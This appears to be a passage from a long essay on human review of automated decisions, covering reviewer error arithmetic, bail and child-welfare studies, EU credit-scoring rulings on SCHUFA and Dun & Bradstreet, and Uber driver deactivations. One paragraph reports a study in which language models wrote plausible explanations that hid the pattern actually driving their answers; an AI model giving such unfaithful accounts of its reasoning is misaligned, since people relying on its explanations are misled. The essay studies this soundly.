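Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the share of the wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the right outputs that he overturns by mistake. Out of N decisions, the reviewer removes N·e·c errors and adds N·(1 − e)·f new ones. Review therefore reduces errors only if

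e·c > (1 − e)·f

If software makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate (e) of 5%, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong decisions fixes 200 errors. If he also overturns 3% of the right ones, he adds 285 errors, raising the total from 500 to 585. If he overturns only 1%, he adds 95, and the total falls to 395. He breaks even when the share of right decisions he overturns (f) is about 2.1%.

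A false alarm rate of 3% sounds low, and a reviewer who is thirteen times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one sounds like a good reviewer. He still does harm, because there are nineteen right decisions for every wrong one. The better the system is, the harder it becomes to improve on it:

| Share of outputs that are wrong (e) | Errors fixed per 10,000 decisions if c = 40% | Review helps if f is below |
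|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3,400 | Any value will do |
| 5% | 200 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.4% |

The first row shows the error rate of MiDAS when it decided alone. At that rate, a reviewer who corrected 40% of the wrong findings would have reduced the total number of errors, even if he had also overturned every correct one. An official who tossed a coin for each claimant would have reduced it too. Michigan needed reviewers who could reach a different answer from the software's, even if they weren't especially skilled.

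The inequality assumes that each decision has two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one makes it right. If the decision is an amount of money, a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another, so c should count only the cases where the reviewer reaches the correct figure. The inequality also treats e, c and f as independent, but they may not be, since a reviewer who sees one mistake in a hundred files may pay less attention than a reviewer who sees one in every three.

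A raw count of errors also treats them all as equally bad, which is rarely sensible. Suppose the reviewer checks only findings of fraud, so that his corrections spare innocent people and his mistakes let guilty people off. If a false accusation is w times as bad as a missed fraud, review is worthwhile when e·c·w > (1 − e)·f. With the numbers above and f at 3%, w must exceed about 1.43. In Michigan a false accusation could cost a claimant five dollars for every dollar of the alleged overpayment, counting the repayment and the fourfold penalty but not the foreclosures. It would be hard to argue for a w below 1.43, so this reviewer would be worth having even though he increases the total number of errors.

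Weighting errors by how bad they are can also show that review does more harm than good. If the reviewer checks the claims the software proposes to pay, looking for ineligible claimants, then at c = 40% and f = 1% he stops 200 improper payments and wrongly cuts off 95 people. That is 105 fewer errors overall, but if cutting off an eligible claimant is five times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the 95 mistakes are as bad as 475 improper payments, and the office should let the software's approvals stand. An agency that says its reviewers "reduce errors" should say which errors they reduce and whom the errors they add harm.

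### Studies of reviewers at work

Measuring c and f is difficult because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers were able to identify wrong outputs in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child-abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores, and researchers later calculated the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

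That is real evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. The screeners could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, while an examiner applying MiDAS's rules had nothing to check the result against. But the study shows only that c was larger than f, which is not enough to satisfy the inequality. The reviewer in the example above also has a c much larger than his f, and he makes things worse. A "wrong" score in this study was one that differed from what the model should have produced, and even the correct score could have been a poor guide to whether the child was in danger.

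In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether American judges improve outcomes when they override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

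An average would hide this. A court that kept every judge's power to override would lose accuracy overall, and one that abolished the power would lose the contribution of the judges who use it well. (Judges may also depart from a prediction for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy.)

A more recent bail study suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendations. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The two studies' results are compatible because they involved different courts and tools, and a weaker tool leaves more errors for a judge to fix. We can therefore infer little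 about other courts and tools from a finding about one tool in one courthouse.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The relative accuracy of the humans and the AI mattered most. The combination tended to beat both when the humans were more accurate, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

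The relevant comparison for oversight is between officials using the software and the software alone, and the pooled result is discouraging when the software is more accurate than an unaided official. A vendor can still truthfully say that officials who use its software outperform officials who don't. The experiments tested systems that are now several years old, and many used short tasks, which are weak evidence about an official who has a claimant's payslips and can phone her. But better software also produces a larger share of right answers that a reviewer can spoil, so there is no reason to expect newer systems to make the reviewer's job easier.

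Scholars disagree about how pessimistic to be about human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* concluded that the vast majority of research shows that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require. That seems too strong as a general claim, given the hotline screeners and the best tenth of the judges. Gaube and colleagues, writing in March 2026, accept that oversight can introduce inaccuracy and bias, but say that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. In Michigan the errors often weren't detectable, because a missing wage record or an undelivered questionnaire doesn't show up as an error on the examiner's screen. The studies do rule out assuming that a reviewer's presence alone improves accuracy.

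### Why override rates cannot settle it

Most offices have no estimate of c or f, but they know how often their reviewers overrule the software, and it is natural to treat that frequency as a measure of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist includes it as an indicator.

But the override rate is e·c + (1 − e)·f, the sum of the corrections and the new mistakes, while the test requires comparing them. The reviewer who fixes 200 of the 500 errors and adds 285 overrules the software 485 times in 10,000, a rate of 4.85%, and leaves 585 errors. Another reviewer who corrects 485 of the 500 errors and overturns no correct decisions has the same override rate but leaves only 15 errors.

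Agreement rates have the same defect, since an agreement rate is just 100% minus the disagreement rate. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99.9% of the time may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be very good. The share of errors detected, another indicator on the checklist, is also inadequate on its own, because an official who rejects every output detects every error.

Appeals give limited evidence of how often the Michigan agency was wrong. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. But people who appeal are not typical of those who receive a decision, and the agency noted that hearings often bring out facts it had never seen.

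A better method is to record what the software proposed before the reviewer acts, then have someone else decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the software's answer or the reviewer's. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software and cases where he overruled it, and both people he cleared and people he penalised. The office doesn't have to let the software act alone, because the recorded proposals show what the software would have done. An office could also slip in files with known errors, though reviewers may behave differently if they learn to look for them. The second person can be wrong too, especially if they apply the same faulty rule, so they should be able to check the payslips and call the claimant.

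## Credit scoring in Germany and Austria: giving reasons

An accurate decision can still leave the person affected with no idea why it went against her. In disputes about credit scores, European courts have worked out much of what justification requires. Usually one company calculates the score and another rejects the customer.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells estimates of how likely people are to pay their debts. It puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights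 as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) says that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effects, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore concluded that the score played a determining role and that producing it was itself the automated decision.

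The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but banks generally don't know how the agency calculated the score.

The CJEU also addressed the dispute over whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. It called the provision a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the exceptions to produce such scores lawfully, and the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided one.

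On this reasoning, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusals if the employee draws strongly on the score. But refusals in "almost all cases" are weak evidence of how strongly employees draw on it, for the same reason that an agreement rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. To tell whether employees consider anything besides the score, a court would have to know what they do when the score conflicts with an applicant's payslips.

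### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain her score. The agency gave her no further information, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough.

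When CK challenged that, the next court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned her on each factor. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU required an explanation that is easier to use. CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the agency had used, and the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from giving one. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

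The Court reasoned that people can't properly respond to an automated decision or contest it unless they understand why it was made. The explanation also had to cover what was "actually applied", so a clear account of some other calculation would not be enough. If the profiling that lost CK her contract differed from the result the agency sent her, the agency had to explain the difference.

The agency could not refuse all this by declaring its method a trade secret. It had to give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests on each side and decide how much CK could see. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law ruled out such a blanket exclusion. Review by the authority or court stops a company from ruling on its own secrecy claim, though the customer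 may still have to trust an official who has seen more than she has.

### How national courts have applied the rulings

German courts then disagreed about whether credit scores must be explained. The Munich regional court LG München II held in its *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) that SCHUFA-style scoring requires no explanation unless there is an Article 22 decision, and it accepted trade secrecy as a defence. Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) required an explanation of which data had affected the score, how, and with what weight, despite trade secrecy. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which had referred OQ's case to Luxembourg, ruled on a consumer who had failed to get a loan with a score of 85.96%. It found that SCHUFA owed the consumer an individual explanation of the factors and weights behind that score, according to PPC Land's *German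 court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

Courts also had to decide how to prove that a score was decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a case in which a Bamberg court inferred this from banks' letters and the score's commercial use, while accepting that lenders might have other reasons too. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026) likewise treats a credit report as having a significant effect if it plays a determining role in another party's decision.

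In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores, and a Dresden court later ordered it to reveal the weights of the main criteria. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) set those judgments aside on 21 October 2026 because the Dresden court had not established that the scores decided anything. But the BGH made this easier to prove by ruling that courts will presume a score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company that turned the person down soon afterwards. It also found that SCHUFA's 2023 letters were inadequate if the claimants are entitled to an explanation. The letters had listed scores and ratings in a table and referred readers to the internet for more.

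Consumer advocates objected that this explanation comes too late. At the hearing, the claimants' lawyer argued that people need it in time to deal with mistakes before a bank refuses them (dpa-AFX, *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*, 2026). In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) complains that the BGH has reduced a right of informational self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The BGH's condition makes sense if the only point of an explanation is to contest a refusal. It makes less sense for someone about to look for a flat, who can get a copy of her data and find the errors in it but won't know which of them matter.

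A new scoring provision takes effect in Germany on 20 November 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) says it will require SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the person has been refused. Hubrig, a lawyer, expects the provision to keep the requirement that the score be decisive, so the courts may have to settle this disagreement as well.

Because of the threshold, an applicant could learn less about a decision when a loan officer weighs her application carefully than when he simply follows the score. If he really weighs it himself, the score is no longer decisive, and she loses her special right to have it explained. She does not necessarily get the officer's reasons instead. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) observe in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that the human in the loop is invisible to the person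 affected, who has no individual right to learn about that human or to contact them.

For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive partly closes this gap. It applies when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person takes part. The borrower can then ask for human intervention, which the directive defines to include a clear explanation of the assessment. The German act implementing the directive also contains the new scoring provision (Noerr, *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026).

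### One refused application

In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks her bank for €6,000 to replace her car. A credit agency scores her at 88, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 90. The loan officer sees the score, declines the application and sends her a standard letter. If she asks for the reasons, she could be asking for four different things.

She could be asking what made the agency's model produce 88. She had opened two store cards in the spring, and the model deducts three points for each. The agency can confirm this by rerunning the calculation without one of the cards, which gives 91, but the loan officer knows none of this.

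She could be asking for reasons that would support the decision, whether or not anybody thought of them. Repayments on an older loan take up 40% of her salary, which would give a cautious lender a good reason to refuse. But the model doesn't use that information and the officer never looked at it.

She could also be asking for the reasons the decision-maker acted on. The officer acted on the fact that 88 is less than 90. If she asked him why store cards should count against her, he would have no answer.

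Finally, she could be asking for an explanation she can contest. "Your score was too low" gives her little to dispute. If the bank tells her that she opened two store cards and would have passed with one, she can reply that one of the cards belongs to another woman with the same name.

Suppose the officer is embarrassed by the standard letter, so he goes through her file, finds the old loan and writes to say that the bank refused her because of the repayments. This is a good reason for a refusal, and she can contest it, but it isn't why the bank refused her. If she proved that she had paid off the loan last month, her score would still be 88 and the bank would still refuse her.

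An accurate explanation of what caused a decision can also be inadequate. A claimant who learns that a change of address raised her fraud score may still ask why moving should count against her.

OQ's problem looks similar in these terms. SCHUFA knew what had caused her score and the lender knew how it had used the score, but neither gave her an account she could contest.

### Does someone have to endorse the reasons?

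The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), draws on the idea that institutions with power over people owe them a public justification for how they use it. On that view, a bank or a ministry must do more than reply that its model is usually right. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from the interests of the person affected. People need to understand an institution's rules so that they can plan around them and object when the rules are bad or misapplied. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. It requires both a causal explanation of how the rules produced the result and a normative explanation of why the institution has those rules.

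One can go further and argue that only someone who endorses the reasons for a decision can justify it, which software can't do. Justifying a refusal means offering something as a good reason for it. Anyone who does that must defend the reason if the applicant challenges it, apply it to the next applicant too, and drop it if it proves indefensible. A scoring model makes no such commitments. It deducts points for store cards because past borrowers with store cards defaulted more often, and it would deduct points for left-handedness if the data had shown the same pattern there.

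I think this is right about endorsement, but it doesn't follow that a human has to review every application.

 

When the bank's credit committee adopts the model, it could endorse the rule once, publish its reasons, and leave software to apply the rule and explain the results. Vredenburgh's explanations are about rules, so they seem compatible with this arrangement. The better argument for assigning a person to each file is that applicants raise points the committee never considered. The nurse might say that she took the second card to get a discount at the checkout and closed it a week later. Someone then has to decide whether a card like that should count, and the published reasons may not cover it.

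### Human reasons can be rationalisations

Critics of the demand for explanations reply that people are opaque too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. A loan officer could similarly reject an applicant because of her accent and sincerely believe the reason was her income.

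Maclure answers that institutions have procedures such as public justification and appeal partly because human minds are limited. That people share a weakness with machines is therefore no reason to excuse it in machines. A written reason also constrains a loan officer even if he made it up. If he says he refused the nurse because of her income, the bank may have to explain why it lent to a colleague of hers who earns less.

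But none of this shows that the officer knows his own reasons, and the objection seriously weakens any test that relies on asking him. The score is easier to examine in one respect, because the agency can rerun the model without the second card, while nobody can repeat the officer's decision with only the accent changed. A bank that tells its officers to use their judgment on top of the score may make better decisions, but the reasons for them will be harder to establish. The bank would have to compare many files to find out whether accents mattered.

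### Software may explain itself better than a clerk

SCHUFA has used a new score since March 2026, which awards points on twelve criteria, and it plans to retire the old scores by the end of 2028, according to dpa-AFX. A program could easily print an applicant's points on each criterion and work out which changes would have helped her most. A busy clerk would probably do this worse. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not require a human to write the explanation. Applicants might prefer to hear it from a person, but that preference is separate from whether the bank has given them reasons.

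Software can also produce plausible reasons that aren't the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions whose right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to the next question, and they wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old now, but the experiment shows why a fluent explanation needs checking against what drove the output. A chatbot's summary of a complicated model might carry this risk, but adding up points from a table doesn't.

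A chatbot could also give the credit committee's reasons for counting store cards, perhaps more persuasively than the officer. But a concession from the chatbot that a card closed within a week shouldn't count would help the nurse only if the bank honored it. Software can therefore do much of the explaining, but people are still needed to take responsibility for the reasons and to answer objections that nobody planned for.

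### The French condition and the test for a reviewer

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public authorities make some individual decisions solely by algorithm, but it attached a condition. The authority must understand and control the system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. An authority therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it must keep secret, or on one that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

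The Council's rule is stricter on secrecy than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. A credit agency can keep using a secret model while a court decides how much to reveal, but a French authority using a secret algorithm must stop letting it decide alone. The Council's conditions concern only decisions made solely by algorithm, however. They may not cover an official who consults a score he can't explain and then signs the decision, even though he knows only what the software's owner was willing to tell him.

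That official should fail a test for justification. To pass, a reviewer must know the grounds actually used and be able to defend them to the person affected, but need not be able to change the result. Someone at the credit agency would pass if she could tell the nurse that each store card lowered her score by three points and explain why the agency thinks store cards matter, even with no say over the loan. The loan officer would fail even if the bank let him make exceptions, because he knows only that the nurse's score of 88 is below the required 90.

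A reviewer who can't change a score will sometimes find that she can't defend it. If the second card belongs to somebody else, she should tell the nurse, who will then need someone with the power to correct the score. The reviewer has still done her job, because the nurse now knows what to contest.

An institution could check this by sampling refusals and asking the reviewer to give the grounds for each without a script. It could then rerun the system without the ground she named. If the result stays the same, she probably named the wrong one, unless two grounds were each enough for a refusal, in which case the applicant needed to hear both. A colleague should also put the applicant's best objection to the reviewer, who might have memorised the factors without knowing why any of them counts. The rerun matters just as much, because an articulate reviewer can defend grounds that nobody used.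 Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK would have failed the rerun, since a very good credit standing can't be the reason an operator refused her a phone.

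## Uber's deactivated drivers: being heard by a person

An institution can tell someone exactly why it has cut off her income without asking for her side. Uber drivers have brought two disputes over decisions that the company made about them without asking for theirs. Both ended up in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Employees had supposedly reviewed the decisions in one dispute, while the Dutch regulator found that nobody had reviewed those in the other.

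### Two groups of drivers

Drivers in France began complaining about suspensions in 2018, according to CPO Magazine. The next year, one of them collected testimonies from 170 others with help from PersonalData.io, a Swiss non-profit. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took their complaint to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint also covered the information drivers received and the transfer of their data outside the EU. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated because the GDPR assigns cross-border cases to the country where the company has its main establishment. The AP fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over the other parts of the complaint before it ruled on the deactivations.

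Meanwhile, a group of mostly British drivers went to court in Amsterdam, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' access to their data. *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021), in the Guardian, reported an early win. That ruling was a default judgment, and Uber said it had not known about the case, so it is poor evidence of how the company made its decisions. Uber contested a second case, brought by four drivers.

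### The review team in Kraków

Uber had sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The court thought the accusations might also affect the drivers' taxi licences, and Uber had warned one of them that it sometimes notified the police.

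Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software, called ERAF, used dozens of rules to flag possible fraud, and two members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Under the team's protocols, they were required to look at facts besides the software's output and either confirm the fraud or rule it out. As written, these protocols call for a better review than the benefits official gives his ninety files.

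The first court to hear the case accepted that argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court notes. The appeal court found that the decisions about three of the drivers rested solely on automated processing and broke Article 22. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result. It also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, according to the ruling as translated in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no example of the team talking to a temporarily blocked driver and then using that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's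 work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The court reached the opposite conclusion in the fourth driver's case. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The court treated a conversation as evidence of human judgment, and its absence as a reason for doubt. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. An analyst could spend an hour comparing a driver's route with traffic reports and reach a sound conclusion without phoning him. This would be good error correction, but it would give the driver no say. And someone with a script and no power to drop the accusation could have interviewed the fourth driver. Records of how often the Kraków team cleared flagged drivers, and on what evidence, would have been better proof than the protocols or the interview.

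The court also held that Uber had wrongly refused to tell the three drivers how it had reached its decisions, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding everything. The interviewed driver's claim failed on this point too. Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, criticises the court in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. On the Dutch court's reading, a company that interviews a driver may owe him less of an explanation, even though he needs one to make any use of the interview.

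The drivers won, but they did not get their explanations promptly. Later in 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order for two of them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### The €824,990,000 fine

On 21 August 2026, the AP announced its decision on the French complaint, fining Uber €824,990,000 for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Uber had also failed to tell drivers enough about the automation. The CNIL describes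 a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. A spokesperson said the fraud process ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber says it now offers human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

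The 126 figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own total, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm. The fine is large mainly because Uber is a large company. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

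Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, recorded in October 2026 that no court had given a final decision. The law firm Mills & Reeve discussed the case on 4 November in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) and mentioned no ruling.

The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different faults. The AP found that Uber had left people out of the decisions entirely, while the Court of Appeal found that Uber could not show what the people involved had contributed. A company could fix the first fault by hiring someone to approve each deactivation and still commit the second. If Uber persuades a court that employees took part in the permanent deactivations, it will still have to show what they contributed.

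The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. But Uber claimed two people in Kraków had looked at the four drivers' cases, and three of those drivers never got to speak to anyone.

### The data shadow

The rule behind both cases goes back to France's data protection act of 1978, which followed a public outcry over a plan to link government files on individuals. The act barred courts from using an automated personality profile to judge someone's behaviour. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for their judgment. The act also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing used against them.

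In *Minding the Machine* (2001), Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, traces what happened next. The European Commission included a similar rule in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. It argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions important to them, and that they lose that chance if a powerful institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow", the profile it has built from their records. In 1992 the Commission added that a computer's output looks objective, so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

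The two concerns call for different remedies. An official who distrusts the software and checks every record has not abdicated anything, but if he never contacts the driver, he is still judging a data shadow. Replacing software with a person therefore addresses the 1990 concern only if the person also finds out what the driver has to say.

The rule became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covered automated evaluations of personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct, a description that fits Uber's ratings and fraud flags fairly well. In some circumstances, a company could make decisions based on these evaluations under a contract if it had safeguards "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 kept the right to express a point of view.

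In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones compares European law, where she finds a right to human involvement meant to protect dignity, with American law, which favored full automation as fair and objective. The American view has some basis here, because a rule that counts detours treats every driver alike, while an interviewer might believe a driver who reminds him of someone he likes. But even a rule applied consistently can fail to account for something a driver knows about his own case.

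### What regulators count as meaningful

The EDPB's predecessor wrote the main European guidelines and revised them in 2018, and the EDPB later endorsed them. As Metikoš explains, they require human involvement that is more than symbolic, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data. When someone requests a review under Article 22(3), the reviewer should assess any additional information the requester provides.

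The AP asked for views on its draft guidance in March 2025. PPC Land reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have real authority to overrule the algorithm and should use it when warranted. This goes further than the European wording, which a reviewer could satisfy by having the authority without ever using it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) instead judges involvement by whether it improves the quality of decisions.

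Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more solely automated decisions than EU law does, including some based on a company's legitimate interests. In return, the company must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement. Under the earlier *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the input data, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

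These criteria serve different purposes, even though all of them are supposed to identify meaningful involvement:

| Criterion | Where it appears | Purpose it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | European guidelines, AP, ICO | Error correction and equity, and needed for a real hearing |
| Competence to review it | European guidelines, ICO, Court of Appeal | Error correction |
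| Considering all the relevant data | European guidelines, ICO | Error correction |
| Overruling the system when warranted | AP | Error correction and equity |
| Improving the quality of decisions | EDPS | Error correction |
| Telling people about automated decisions | British Act | Justification |
| Taking in what the person says | GDPR, European guidelines on requested reviews, British Act | Dignity, and often error correction |

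Most of the list could apply to an auditor who never speaks to a driver. The EDPS's definition is the hardest to reconcile with dignity. Suppose Uber correctly suspects a driver of accepting trips he had no intention of completing. An employee calls him, hears his account, checks it and confirms the deactivation. The decision was already right, so the call didn't improve it. If "quality" means accuracy, the call added nothing meaningful by that definition, though the driver might reasonably care a great deal about having had it.

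### A test for being heard

The Uber cases suggest a test of whether an ordinary, non-lethal decision respects the person it affects. That person must be able to explain their side to someone who considers it and can act on it.

In a hypothetical case, the software flags a driver in Lyon for driving eleven kilometres on a trip that should have been seven. The recorded distance is accurate, but the driver knows that a burst water main had closed the direct route, and the software has no record of the closure.

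The driver can only give his side if he knows what he is accused of. A message that mentions "fraudulent activities" leaves him to guess which of several hundred trips Uber means. Uber argued in Amsterdam that disclosing details of its anti-fraud process would help people evade it. This is a fair concern about the detection rules, but the date of a trip and the length of a detour reveal very little about them. The driver may also need an interpreter or a union representative, because otherwise the test would mostly benefit drivers who speak well on the phone.

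Someone attends to what he says if they understand his point and respond to it. The reply "We checked, and the road was open by then" does this, because it only makes sense as an answer to his explanation. He may not like it, but it gives him something to dispute. "We have reviewed your case carefully" could be sent whatever he had said, or if he had said nothing.

The listener must have some power to act, because asking a driver for his side after the matter is settled treats what he says as irrelevant. This is true even though dignity is supposed to matter when it doesn't change the outcome. The listener needn't be the most senior person involved, provided they can restore the driver's account or put his point to someone who will consider it and can restore it. The sympathetic benefits official fails this test because they can't change anything, and the former auditor, who catches nearly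 every mistake, fails it because they speak to nobody.

To check whether drivers are being heard, a regulator could sample deactivations, find the best point each driver made, and see whether anyone answered it. It could also see whether drivers who sent good evidence got their accounts back. A low reinstatement rate, like a low override rate, might only mean that the software was usually right. But it would be suspicious if a driver could prove that the road was closed and still not get his account back.

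Whether the driver must be heard by a person is open to challenge. A chatbot with access to road-closure records could take the driver's explanation at three in the morning, confirm it and restore his account within a minute. If a hearing matters because what he says can affect the result, the chatbot gives him more than a call centre would. The Commission's 1990 argument about taking part in decisions doesn't clearly exclude the chatbot either. A defender of human hearings has to argue that people are owed the attention of someone who can understand their loss, however fast a chatbot is.

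### Before or after the account closes

Uber's current policies let drivers dispute a suspension. Mills & Reeve conclude that a person should remain available to step in when someone feels automation has treated them unfairly. Verdier wanted a person involved before the decision. Article 22(3) allows a later review, but only where the company may lawfully automate the decision.

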